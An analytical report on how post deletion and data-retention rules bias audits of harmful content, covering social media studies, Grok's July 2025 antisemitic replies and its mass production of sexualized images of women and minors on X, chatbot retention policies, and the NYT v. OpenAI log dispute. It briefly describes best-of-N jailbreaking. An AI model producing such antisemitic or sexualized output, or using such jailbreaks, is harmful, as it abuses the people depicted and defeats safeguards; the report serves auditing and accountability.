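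Only 53.57% of political posts were still online, compared with 79.15% of other posts. Political posts' share would therefore fall from about 9.7% of the original feed to about 6.8% of the surviving posts. But this result comes from a single account that was shown few political posts. The language model that sorted the TikTok posts was instructed to score how strongly each video supported the AfD, with zero for videos that rejected the party, so the posts labeled "political" may mostly be videos in the AfD's favor.

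Bekavac and Mayer conclude that the research tools retain comparatively "safe" posts, and that studies using these tools risk underestimating harm. This may well be true of posts that moderators remove. But they did not label any posts as harmful or harmless, so their data don't show how the large losses they found change the prevalence of harm.

TikTok and Meta also make this difficult to check. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and erase any post the API no longer returns. Meta sends out lists of posts that have become invalid and requires researchers to certify that they have erased those posts. An auditor who follows these rules loses the kind of earlier copy that made the Twitter comparisons possible.

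### Short-lived posts on Facebook

The software that collected Goldstein and colleagues' Facebook data checked for new posts only once a day, so it was more likely to catch posts that stayed up longer. A post that stays up for at least 24 hours will be online during at least one check. A six-hour post that is equally likely to be published at any time of day has about a one in four chance of being online during a check.

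Fast removals were common even among the posts that the software collected. In the three weeks before the week of the Capitol riot, it last recorded half of the removed posts within 21 hours of publication and about 90% within 30 hours. Many others were probably published and removed between two visits. The collection also lacks posts that Facebook blocked before publication.

The data cover about two million posts by 2,551 US news publishers and commentators from mid-December 2020 to mid-January 2021. Only 10,811 of them (about 0.5%) disappeared, but pages known for spreading misinformation received 66.1% of the likes, comments and shares on those posts, compared with 28.2% on the posts that remained.

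Even so, these deletions would barely have changed an audit of how much of this activity went to misinformation pages. Removed posts accounted for only about 0.7% of all likes, comments and shares, so an audit done after the removals would have put the misinformation pages' share at 28.2% instead of about 28.5%. Deletion can be highly selective and still cause almost no bias if very little is deleted. The bias could be much larger for a narrow category that Facebook targeted, such as posts containing the phrase "Stop the Steal". Facebook announced on January 11 that it would remove those posts.

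Goldstein and colleagues argue that Facebook removed most of the missing posts, because posts on many different pages disappeared after similar intervals and a wave of older posts vanished just after Facebook announced the new policy. But the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children told them that it routinely takes down posts about missing children once the child is found. It had removed 185 posts in the dataset, and an auditor who treated every missing post as a rule violation would have counted all of them.

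### Why people withdraw their posts

Reddit offers better evidence on authors' motives. It has thousands of discussion forums, where most people use pseudonyms and volunteer moderators enforce each forum's rules. Researchers can identify deleted posts because Pushshift, an outside archive, saved new posts soon after publication.

Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, checked posts from March 2022 about five months later. Users had deleted between 43% and 54% of their posts in three popular advice forums, about 32% in forums on topics such as depression and addiction, and about 20% in technology forums. Most deletions came within the first week. A researcher who collected posts a month after publication would therefore have too few requests for personal advice relative to questions about computers, even if no one had posted anything abusive.

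Reagle also interviewed 30 people who had deleted posts. Ten feared exposure, often because anyone who clicked on their username could see the post alongside everything else they had written. Nine had received an answer or no longer had the problem. Four had changed their minds or posted in a passing mood, and another four felt attacked or misunderstood. One interviewee deleted posts that became too popular, in case the people described in them recognized the story, and another deleted posts that attracted little response.

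Only about 7% of the people contacted replied, and someone who had deleted an abusive post may have been less willing to discuss it. The interviews show that people delete posts for many harmless reasons, but not how common each reason is.

Abusive language makes deletion more likely, as Vargo, Hopp and Masullo found in *Deciding to Delete Posts on Reddit* (2024). They randomly sampled 1.09 million posts from 100 of Reddit's most active forums in 2021 and 2022. Their authors had deleted 23.8% of the posts and moderators had deleted 23.4%. The researchers scored the language with Perspective, the tool Elmas used for Twitter, and estimated how each score related to deletion, holding the others constant. The table shows how the odds of deletion change when a score rises from its minimum of 0 to its maximum of 1.

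| Type of language | Odds of deletion by the author | Odds of deletion by a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity | × 6.76 | × 5.58 |
| Insults | × 3.30 | × 0.68 |
| Threats | × 1.65 | × 1.34 |
| Profanity | × 0.34 | × 1.10 |

Hardly any posts score close to 1 for attacks on identity, such as racist remarks, so the effect is usually much smaller than the result suggests. The average score was 0.02, and for a typical difference between posts (0.05), the odds that the author deletes the post rise by only about 10%. For a post that scores 0.5, the chance that its author deletes it would rise from roughly 24% to 45%. A late audit of Reddit would probably underestimate how common such attacks are. It might overestimate how common profanity is, since authors were less likely to delete profane posts and moderators were only slightly more likely to remove them.

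These scores explain very little about which posts disappear. The usual measures of model fit were between 0.004 and 0.02, where 0 means that the scores do not help at all, so most deletions must have had other causes. Vargo and colleagues also used the language model GPT-4 to suggest reasons from the titles of deleted posts, which included repetition, privacy and broken forum rules. These reasons are guesses, because nobody asked the people who wrote the posts.

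Minaei, Mondal and Kate (2020), in *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy Experiences, Expectations, and Measures*, did ask. The 156 survey participants who had deleted posts could give several reasons:

| Reason for deleting posts | Share of those who had deleted any |
|---|---|
| No longer relevant | 64% |
| Correcting spelling, grammar or facts | 49% |
| Too little attention | 29% |
| Cleaning up a profile for a new relationship | 23% |
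| Cleaning up a profile for a new job | 23% |
| Drugs, alcohol or sexual content | 12% |
| Racial, religious or political content | 10% |
| Controversy or harassment | 8% |
| Violence or cursing | 7% |

The most common reasons for deleting posts have nothing to do with abuse, and the timing participants reported is consistent with this. On average, 24% of their deletions came within two minutes of posting, when people tend to notice typos, and 35% came after more than a week. But the survey counted people rather than posts, and a few users could write many of the abusive posts that later disappear. An auditor therefore can't use it to determine what share of deleted posts was harmful.

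## Counting Grok's harmful posts and images on X

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on X who mention @Grok in a post to ask a question or request an altered picture. With standalone chatbots, users decide for themselves whether to share an answer, as AI Forensics notes in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). An auditor can search for Grok's replies and sample them like any other posts on X, but will miss those that have already disappeared.

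### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On July 8, 2025, the @Grok account published antisemitic replies, some of which praised Adolf Hitler or used the name "MechaHitler". xAI deleted many of them and later blamed a code change that had been live for 16 hours. By then users had taken screenshots, and news outlets had quoted the worst replies.

The screenshots show that Grok published antisemitic replies, and the number of different, authentic replies in them is a minimum for the total. They can't show what share of Grok's replies were antisemitic, because people rarely screenshot harmless ones, so almost every reply in the collection is antisemitic. Suppose people saved 200 antisemitic replies. If Grok published 20,000 replies in those 16 hours, at least 1% were antisemitic, but if it published two million, the minimum is only 0.01%. Sampling the replies still on X would not help either,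 because xAI had deleted antisemitic ones and almost none would appear in the sample.

Descriptions of striking examples from later incidents also remain after the posts have disappeared. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) describes an image that Grok made at Musk's request, although the image is gone.

### Sexualized images in December 2025 and January 2026

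Several groups collected samples during the next large incident. In late December 2025, X began letting users edit any posted image with Grok in one click. Many used the feature to undress women and children in photos that other people had posted. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests multiplied. In the *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images on X in the nine days from December 31, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Around January 9, X restricted the feature to paying users, and about a week later it announced a block on putting real people in revealing clothing.

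Conger and colleagues had AI models look for sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) used a broader definition, covering photorealistic images of anyone in a sexual pose, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, counted people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini.

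| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 29 to January 8 | December 31 to January 8 | December 25 to January 1 |
| Images analyzed | 20,000, chosen at random | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | 20,000, with no filter for content |
| Classifier | AI tool | Two AI models | Google's Gemini |
| Checks by people | Images of children | A selection | 100 images |
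| Share found | 65% sexualized | At least 41% sexualized images of women | 53% with people in minimal attire |
| Scaled up to | 4.6 million images | 4.4 million images | Not scaled up |
| Estimated number | 3.0 million | At least 1.8 million | None |

The shares differ mainly because the studies use different definitions. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images with minimal attire showed women, so about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal attire. That is close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found, although the two samples barely overlap in time.

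The center's figure has very little sampling error. Its classifier flagged 12,995 of the 20,000 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 64.3% to 65.6%, or 2.97 to 3.03 million images. Classifier errors could change the figure by much more. Red Hot Cyber identifies the classifier as OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and, like the center, reports an F1 score of 95%. That score combines the share of flagged images that are sexualized with the share of sexualized images that are flagged. An F1 score of 95% would put the true share at about 59% if all the errors were false alarms, and at about 72% if all were misses. Across that range, the number of sexualized images would be between 2.7 and 3.3 million.

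Sampling error matters more for images of children, because the center found only 101 sexualized images of people who were clearly under 18. Each represents about 231 images on X, which gives an estimate of 23,338, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors probably make this estimate too low, because reviewers could discard adults whom the AI tool had mistaken for children but would not have seen children it had missed. The estimate also leaves out about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children, according to Red Hot Cyber.

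About 2% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, most of them not in minimal attire. A manual search of that 2% found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample, compared with the center's 0.5%. The lower rate may be due to Bouchaud's narrower definition or to the sample's earlier dates, when fewer people were using the feature. X may also have removed some of these images before Bouchaud collected the sample.

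### Whether the counts are minimums

Deletion can only make these counts too low, and the error grows the later the posts were saved. Bouchaud collected all the posts on January 2, when the oldest were eight days old, and so missed any that were gone by then. Conger and colleagues took their total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, but do not say whether it captured the posts live or searched for them afterward.

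Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, a news report on the center's estimate, mentions that many analytics services for X are thought to have reliable data because they use the platform's API. But reliability also depends on how soon a service queries the API, since one that queries every few minutes will catch almost everything, while one that queries a week later will not.

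The center's sample includes images that later disappeared. Engadget reports that by January 15, a week after the period ended, 29% of the 101 sexualized images of children in the sample were still accessible on X, so about 72 were gone. Someone must therefore have recorded these posts before most of the removals, but the sample may still be missing images that X deleted within hours.

The possible error is larger for some figures than for others. Suppose X had removed a tenth of all sexualized images, and no other images, before the center's data were recorded. The true number would be 3.3 million instead of 3.0 million, but the prevalence would rise only from 65% to about 67%, because sexualized images already make up most of the total. If X had instead removed half of the sexualized images of children early, the true number of those images would be about 47,000, twice the estimate.

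Sampling later would also have made a large difference. Suppose the center had drawn its sample from the images still on X on January 15 and scaled the result up to the same 4.6 million. It would have estimated about 7,100 sexualized images of children if 95% of all the images had survived, or 13,500 if only half had. The center followed up only on the images of children, and without a retention rate for the rest, nobody can say which estimate is closer. Bouchaud reports that most of the content collected on January 2 was still online when the report came out a few days later, which would fit the higher rate, but gives no percentage.

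A count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh shows how hard it is to recognize missing posts from outside X. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Oh examined 24 hours of @Grok images in early January and identified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or "nudifying". TechSpot also reports Oh's estimate that 85% of Grok's images were sexualized, the highest prevalence in any of these studies. If both figures describe the same day, Oh's collection held about 7,900 images an hour. Conger and colleagues report a total that averages more than 20,000 an hour. Oh may have chosen a quiet day, or the collection may have missed over half of the images, through deletion or for some other reason.

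None of the estimates gives a minimum number of images made without consent. The center did not look at the prompts or the original pictures, so its three million include images of people who agreed to be shown, people who never existed and photos that were already sexualized. Later accounts often omit this caveat. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, describes all three million as non-consensual. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But 23,000 is the middle of a range, and the center's definition of a sexualized image includes swimwear, so some of the images may not meet the legal definition of such material.

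The requests themselves provide some evidence on consent. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, and The Guardian reported that nearly three quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Multiplying that share by three million would be wrong, because the posts are requests, some of which Grok may have refused.

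### Who removed the images

Three parties can make a Grok image harder to find. X, which hosts the post, can remove it. xAI, which operates the @Grok account, can delete it, and this counts as author withdrawal in this report. The user who asked for the image can delete the request, but Grok's reply is a separate post under another account and normally stays up.

The follow-up on the center's sample doesn't show which of them acted. X's public statements suggest it was the platform. In one from January, quoted by the Christian Post, the company says it removes child sexual abuse material and non-consensual nudity and acts against accounts that break its rules. But xAI owned X at the time, so the same company moderated the posts and ran the account that had published them. An outsider could hardly tell whether it had removed a post as the platform or withdrawn it as the account's operator.

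Account suspensions reduced the bias in estimates of prevalence from the Twitter data, because suspending someone for abuse also removed that person's harmless tweets. If X suspends a user for requesting an illegal image, the user's posts disappear but Grok's reply stays up. X or xAI has to delete that reply separately, and Grok's harmless replies remain. Late samples of Grok's output are therefore likely to underestimate the prevalence of whatever the company removes, and by more than late samples of Twitter underestimated hate speech.

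The center found that images from removed posts still opened for anyone who had the file's direct web address. An auditor who had saved the addresses before the posts were removed could therefore recover images that a search of X would no longer find. This would help in checking an existing sample, but not in drawing a new one.

X has also made it harder for outsiders to obtain early copies. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that the company blocked a study of such images by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

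### The drop in mid-January

AI Forensics took another sample after X had tightened its rules. On January 13 and 14, fewer than 10% of the images showed people in minimal attire, compared with about half at the turn of the year. An auditor can't tell from this drop alone whether Grok was making fewer such images or X was deleting them faster, because either would lower the share in a public sample.

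Deletion alone is unlikely to explain the drop in share from 53% to 10%. X would have had to remove so many of these images that they survived only a tenth as often as the others. Yet X left 29% of the sexualized images of children online for a week or more, and it had more reason to remove those than pictures of adults in bikinis. Conger and colleagues also saw Grok ignore most requests for bikinis after the change, although it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The mix of users changed too, with verified users requesting 22% of the images before the restriction to paying subscribers and nearly all of them afterward.

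### Images that never reach X

The new limits on X did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual images in private. Someone who could no longer get an image from @Grok could request it there, and the public samples would show only the decline on X. The fall to below 10% is therefore weak evidence of how many sexualized images Grok was making in total.

Private images may also be worse than public ones. AI Forensics reports that Grok's app and website produced full nudity and sexual acts, far more explicit than what appeared on X. *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026), from the British child protection group the Internet Watch Foundation, describes topless images of girls on a dark web forum, where users said they had made them with Grok. No sample of X posts would contain these images, and nobody outside xAI knows how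 many others there are. Pictures made on Grok.com are private by default, as International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) explains, so the links users share give only a partial view.

Deletion is a minor problem for images made in the Grok app compared with the fact that they were never public. A public sample contains none of them, harmful or harmless, so an auditor has nothing to reweight. Applying the 65% from X to the app would assume that people ask for the same things in private as in public.

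### What the company said and what regulators did

X and xAI did not respond when Conger and colleagues asked for comment. The @Grok account had already posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards", quoted in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026), but the chatbot may have generated that post like any other reply. In September 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) reported that Musk denied having known about any "naked underage images" from Grok. The center's estimate does not directly contradict his denial, since an image can count as sexualized without nudity.

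X gave a longer answer in November, after Oregon and Virginia had sued SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. X blamed users who worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and said it had acted promptly (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). But AI Forensics had found that simple, direct prompts were enough. In the quoted passages, X neither disputes the outside counts nor says how many images it deleted.

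The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation in January 2026 and moved to its decision phase in October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The same article cites a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualized images on request, even when the user said the person shown had not consented. Prompting Grok directly avoids the deletion problem because testers see every answer, but it measures what Grok will do when asked, not how often users ask.

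The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026. The Commission may be able to estimate the number of harmful posts and images more accurately than any outside group, because on January 8 it ordered X to keep all internal documents and data related to Grok until the end of 2026. If those data include the images that X and xAI deleted, investigators could draw a random sample from everything Grok published and compare it with what the public could still find.

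## What AI companies keep, delete and never store

Most chatbots have no public feed like Grok's replies on X, so later audits of their answers depend on what the company has kept. The table shows what happens to a chat in a personal ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini account, mainly according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

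| What the user does | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stays until the user deletes it | Stays until the user deletes it | Goes after 18 months by default |
| Deletes the chat | Goes within 30 days | Goes within 30 days | Goes, but chats read by reviewers stay up to 3 years |
| Uses a temporary chat | Goes within 30 days | Goes within 30 days | Goes after 72 hours |
| Opts out of training | Stays until the user deletes it | Stays until the user deletes it | New chats go after 72 hours |
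| Closes the account | Goes within 30 days | Goes, no deadline given | No deadline given |
| Date of the rules | November 2026 | Undated | August 2026 |

Anthropic calls its temporary chats "incognito" chats. The 30-day limit on storing them comes from its rules for business customers, *How long do you store my organization's data?*, which make an exception for chats flagged as policy violations. OpenAI allows itself 30 days to erase a deleted chat or a closed account, though a US court suspended its deletions for part of 2025.

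OpenAI does not erase a deleted chat if it has already removed the identifying details and separated the chat from the user's account, or if it has security or legal reasons to keep the chat. A file that ChatGPT creates can also stay in the user's library after the chat is deleted, so auditors could find that files and text are retained at different rates.

Claude users can allow Anthropic to train on their chats, and the company may then keep de-identified copies for up to five years. The software vendor Char dates this choice to August 2025. The permission covers only chats started or resumed after the user turns the setting on, and Anthropic does not train future models on incognito or deleted chats. An auditor using a sample of Claude's training data would therefore miss all the users who declined, as well as other users' deleted and incognito chats.

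Opting out of training affects the three logs differently. OpenAI does not list its training setting among the things that affect retention, and a Claude user who opts out still has a chat history. Gemini's Keep Activity setting controls both training and chat history. A user who turns it off to avoid training also stops future chats from being saved to their history, and Google keeps those chats for only 72 hours unless the user sends feedback.

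### Fixed schedules and users' choices

When a company deletes every chat at the same age, a chat's content doesn't affect whether it is deleted, so a sample from a 30-day log gives an unbiased estimate of prevalence for those 30 days. The auditor's only mistake would be to apply that estimate to a longer period. If a new model halved the rate of harmful answers in June, a 30-day log sampled in December would show only the lower rate.

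Users' choices are more likely to depend on content. Even Google's 18-month schedule is partly a choice, because users can change it to 3 or 36 months or turn it off. People who choose three months may discuss different things from people who never open the settings. Google also suggests a temporary chat for "info that you don't want Gemini to remember". If people follow that advice, temporary chats contain more private matters than saved ones.

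Users choose a temporary chat before they see any answer, so that choice can depend on the topic but not on what the chatbot writes. They delete a chat afterward, so deletion can depend on both. For example, a user who gets a disturbing answer to an ordinary cooking question may delete the chat, but would have had no reason to make it temporary. The difference is slightly less clear in ChatGPT because, according to OpenAI, users can save a temporary chat as a regular one, which lets them keep the useful answers and leave the bad ones to expire.

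### How many chats disappear, and why

None of the three companies appears to publish the share of chats that users delete or hold in temporary mode. Without that figure, an auditor can't tell whether the missing chats matter. Suppose 1% of the answers in saved chats are harmful and temporary chats produce 5% of all answers. If harmful answers are three times as common in temporary chats, the true prevalence is 1.1%, and an audit of saved chats is nearly right. If they are 20 times as common, the true prevalence is 1.95%, and the audit's estimate of 1% is about half of that.

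There is some evidence on how people feel about their chats. In 2025, Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, reported a survey of 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Of these, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and they rated them as more sensitive than emails or social media posts. Many nevertheless discussed private subjects with ChatGPT:

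| Topic | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Health or wellness | 47% |
| Personal finances | 35% |
| Mental health support | 27% |
| Personal relationships | 21% |
| Legal guidance | 13% |
| Sexual or erotic subjects | 6% |

Respondents' agreement that their chats would stay private averaged only 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. This gives people a motive to delete chats, but the survey did not cover whether respondents had done so. They might not bother if they doubt that deletion works, and Tran and colleagues cite interviews by Ma and colleagues in which users worried about whether they could permanently delete their chats.

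Users' habit of deleting private chats could bias two audits in opposite directions. Many private chats are harmless, such as one with a correct answer about a rash. If people mostly delete chats like that, harmful answers become a larger share of what remains. But an auditor looking for dangerous advice to people in distress would expect to find it in conversations about mental health. If users delete those conversations more often than others, the audit will probably underestimate how common such advice is.

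Asking people directly may not settle the question. The respondents reported much less sexual roleplay, creative writing and programming than studies of chat logs had found. Tran and colleagues suggest this may reflect a gap between what people say and do, though the survey and the logs covered different users. People reluctant to mention a topic in a survey may be just as reluctant to say they deleted a chat about it.

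Surveys on why social media users delete posts are a poor substitute for data on why people delete chats, because some common reasons, such as too little attention from readers, don't apply to private chats. Other reasons could apply, such as a question that no longer matters.

### Why flagged chats can last longer

Social media moderators usually make harmful content harder to find. But an AI company that detects misuse has a reason to keep the conversation, which it may need to investigate the user or improve its safeguards.

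Anthropic has the most specific rule for chats that may break its policies. If its automated classifiers flag a personal or business chat as violating its usage policy, it keeps the prompts and answers for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. OpenAI reserves the right to keep chats longer for security reasons but doesn't say how long. Google keeps some data longer to prevent abuse, also without a fixed period. Its three-year rule for chats read by human reviewers includes chats they read to look for violations.

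An ordinary Claude chat can stay in a user's history indefinitely, so in a personal account the two-year rule makes a difference mainly when the user deletes the chat. Suppose Claude gives 100,000 answers, of which 2,000 are harmful, and users delete 30% of the harmful answers and 10% of the others. If Anthropic kept no flagged copies, 1,400 harmful answers and 88,200 others would remain, and an audit would find that 1.56% of answers were harmful instead of 2%.

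Now suppose that the classifiers flag 80% of harmful answers and mistakenly flag 1% of the others, and that the auditor can also see the flagged copies of deleted chats. The retained pool then holds 1,880 harmful answers and about 88,300 others, so the estimated prevalence is 2.08%. This is slightly too high, even though users deleted harmful answers three times as often as others. If Anthropic erases the flagged copies after two years, an auditor who later examined the same answers would get 1.56% again.

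The effect is far larger where everything else expires. By default, Anthropic deletes the prompts and answers that businesses send and receive through its API within 30 days. Take a million such answers, 5,000 of them harmful (0.5%), and the same classifiers. After the deadline, the company would hold 4,000 harmful answers and 9,950 harmless ones:

0.5% × 0.80 / 0.01395 ≈ 28.7%

An auditor who treated this archive as a sample of all traffic would overestimate the prevalence of harmful answers by a factor of 57, but would still undercount them because the 1,000 that the classifiers missed are gone.

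These calculations assume that the audit and the classifiers agree on what is harmful, which they often won't. A classifier built to detect cyberattacks or biological weapons isn't designed to flag a wrong drug dose or an invented court case, so the archive would keep such answers no longer than any others. The archive may also contain many chats in which the user asked for something forbidden and Claude refused. An auditor of outputs would have to label those refusals harmless, even though the company was right to flag the chats.

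Feedback creates another archive of this kind. Anthropic keeps chats for five years when the user has rated an answer or reported a bug. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, and if Keep Activity is off, it collects the last 24 hours of the user's chats with the feedback. Complaints make bad answers last longer than good ones, while "thumbs up" ratings have the opposite effect. The retention rules don't show whether more users complain or click "thumbs up".

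### Which analyses depend on flagged chats

An investigation of misuse usually starts from flagged accounts or chats. Like the screenshots of Grok's antisemitic replies, these establish a minimum number of cases but not how common they are.

Google's human reviewers read a less selective set of chats from Gemini and judge whether the answers were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful. Some reviews are meant to improve the product and others to enforce Google's rules. Google does not explain in its privacy notice how it chooses these chats, so the share of harmful answers could be higher or lower among them than among all Gemini chats.

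A company can avoid most of the problem by counting flags as the model produces answers. If classifiers run on every request, the company can divide the number of flags by the number of requests without storing any text, and later deletions can't change the result. The figure still depends on the classifier's accuracy, which nobody can check against the original answers once they are gone. Anthropic keeps scores for seven years and text for two, so for up to five years it can count its old flags but not verify them. Companies' published statistics often use ordinary traffic instead of flagged archives, and they have their own exclusions.

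### Business customers and zero data retention

Businesses that use a model through an API have separate rules. The table covers the main arrangements, based on OpenAI's developer documentation, Anthropic's business rules and Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which applies to its most capable models.

| Arrangement | In the first 30 days | Afterward | Date of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
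| OpenAI, standard | Prompts and answers in abuse logs | Only what the law or protection from harm requires | Autumn 2026 |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | No text | No text | Autumn 2026 |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Only flagged content | Flagged content, no limit given | Autumn 2026 |
| Anthropic, standard | Prompts and answers | Flagged content, up to 2 years | Undated |
| Anthropic, most capable models | Prompts and answers | Flagged content | June 9, 2026 |

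Text can survive outside OpenAI's standard logs, because some API features store conversations until the customer deletes them. Zero data retention requires OpenAI's approval and does not cover every feature. Even then, OpenAI keeps any uploaded image that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that US law requires the company to report such material. An auditor who found only these images in a customer's records could not tell how the customer normally used the model.

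A company with zero data retention can still check each request as it comes in, but some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Each variation may look unremarkable by itself. For this reason, Anthropic ended zero data retention by default on its most capable models on June 9, 2026, when it introduced Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models under this rule, which since November 9 have included Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

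Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a different solution. Its system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across requests while the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive only a signal with the type of risk and its severity, so they could count the signals but could not read the answers to find out how many were false alarms.

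Anthropic then moved in the same direction, announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1 (Anthropic, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, and their staff receive the warnings. The system entered public beta on November 24 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Under this arrangement the outputs exist for a while, but in separate stores belonging to many companies. An auditor sampling all business traffic would need permission from each company, and the companies with the most to hide could refuse.

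The changes also make it risky to compare Anthropic's logs over time. From June to the end of August, businesses generally had to accept 30-day retention to use Fable 5. In September Anthropic began offering eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor as a temporary measure. Many of the customers that had asked for more privacy were in regulated industries such as banking and health care. If their employees misuse the model less than other people do, the share of harmful answers in Anthropic's log would have risen when their chats were no longer kept, even if the model and its users behaved as before.

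Under Safety Retention, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag, but it still doesn't retain anything else. An auditor therefore can't tell from the stored items whether the customer's misuse was routine or rare, even if there are many items and all of them are harmful.

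Under the other, called Private Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests in encrypted logs that people normally cannot read. If the sample is random and OpenAI records the sampling rate, an automated audit could weight the data to restore the true proportions of flagged and other content. For example, if OpenAI kept every flagged answer and 1% of the rest, the audit would count each sampled answer 100 times, so the flagged ones would no longer dominate the estimate. OpenAI's developer documentation does not specify how it chooses the sample.

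### Models that run on the user's own computer

Some developers publish an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The prompts and answers stay on that computer, so the developer has no log of them. If someone rents access to the same model from a hosting company, that company may keep a log under its own rules.

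Tran and colleagues cite studies of organizations in medicine, journalism and fact-checking that adopted open models to avoid exposing confidential data. These organizations' outputs are missing from AI companies' logs for reasons that have little to do with harm. Other people may choose a local model because nobody can flag their requests or suspend their account. Neither group's size is known, so we can't assume that local use is more or less harmful than ChatGPT use.

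When people run other models at home, an audit of ChatGPT's answers is unaffected, but an audit of how often people use AI to write scams misses those uses. Weighting can't correct for this gap, just as it can't for the private images from Grok's app. For example, scammers who switched to local models after a commercial chatbot tightened its safeguards would stop appearing in the company's log.

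## Deleted ChatGPT logs in the New York Times lawsuit

A copyright lawsuit against OpenAI has produced the most direct public dispute over whether deleted chats differ from the ones people keep. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build their AI models. Other publishers followed, including the Daily News, Ziff Davis and the Center for Investigative Reporting. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the case depends partly on whether chatbots compete unfairly with the news outlets whose work they use.

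The publishers also say that ChatGPT reproduces their articles in its answers, which the parties call "regurgitation". eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that they wanted OpenAI's stored chats to find examples and to test its defenses. One defense is fair use, a rule of US law that permits some copying without a license. A few examples can prove that ChatGPT copied an article, but the court needs a representative sample of all chats to judge how common copying is.

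### The orders of May 2025

In January 2025, The Times and the Daily News asked the court to make OpenAI keep every ChatGPT prompt and answer, including those users had deleted. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, refused to order such "wholesale preservation". But at a hearing on January 22, she described a hypothetical user who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. Those chats would be missing because of what they contained, so the data would be missing not at random.

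The publishers renewed their request in May. OpenAI had told the court only that it had not retained a "fraction" of consumer chats, while the publishers suggested in their letter that the number was significant. On May 13, Wang (2025, *Order*) directed OpenAI to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. The order applied only from then on, and OpenAI said it could not recover chats it had already deleted.

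OpenAI asked for reconsideration two days later, arguing that the deleted chats would add nothing to the tens of billions it had kept. Wang refused on May 16. Wang's second *Order* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI was assuming "no material difference" between the deleted and retained pools. If so, deletion would not affect a representative sample, but OpenAI had not addressed the question. Wang encouraged both sides to propose a way to find out whether the chats marked for deletion "differ in any material way from the retained logs".

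Wang's first order had made such a test possible, because OpenAI now had to keep both pools at the same time and could compare them directly.

### Would people delete these chats more often?

The publishers told the court that the "prevalence of harmful outputs is higher in the destroyed data". They argued that someone who uses ChatGPT to get around a paywall has a reason to delete the evidence, and that news of the lawsuit strengthens that reason. They had no figures to prove the higher prevalence, and could hardly have had any, because OpenAI held the retained chats and had erased the others.

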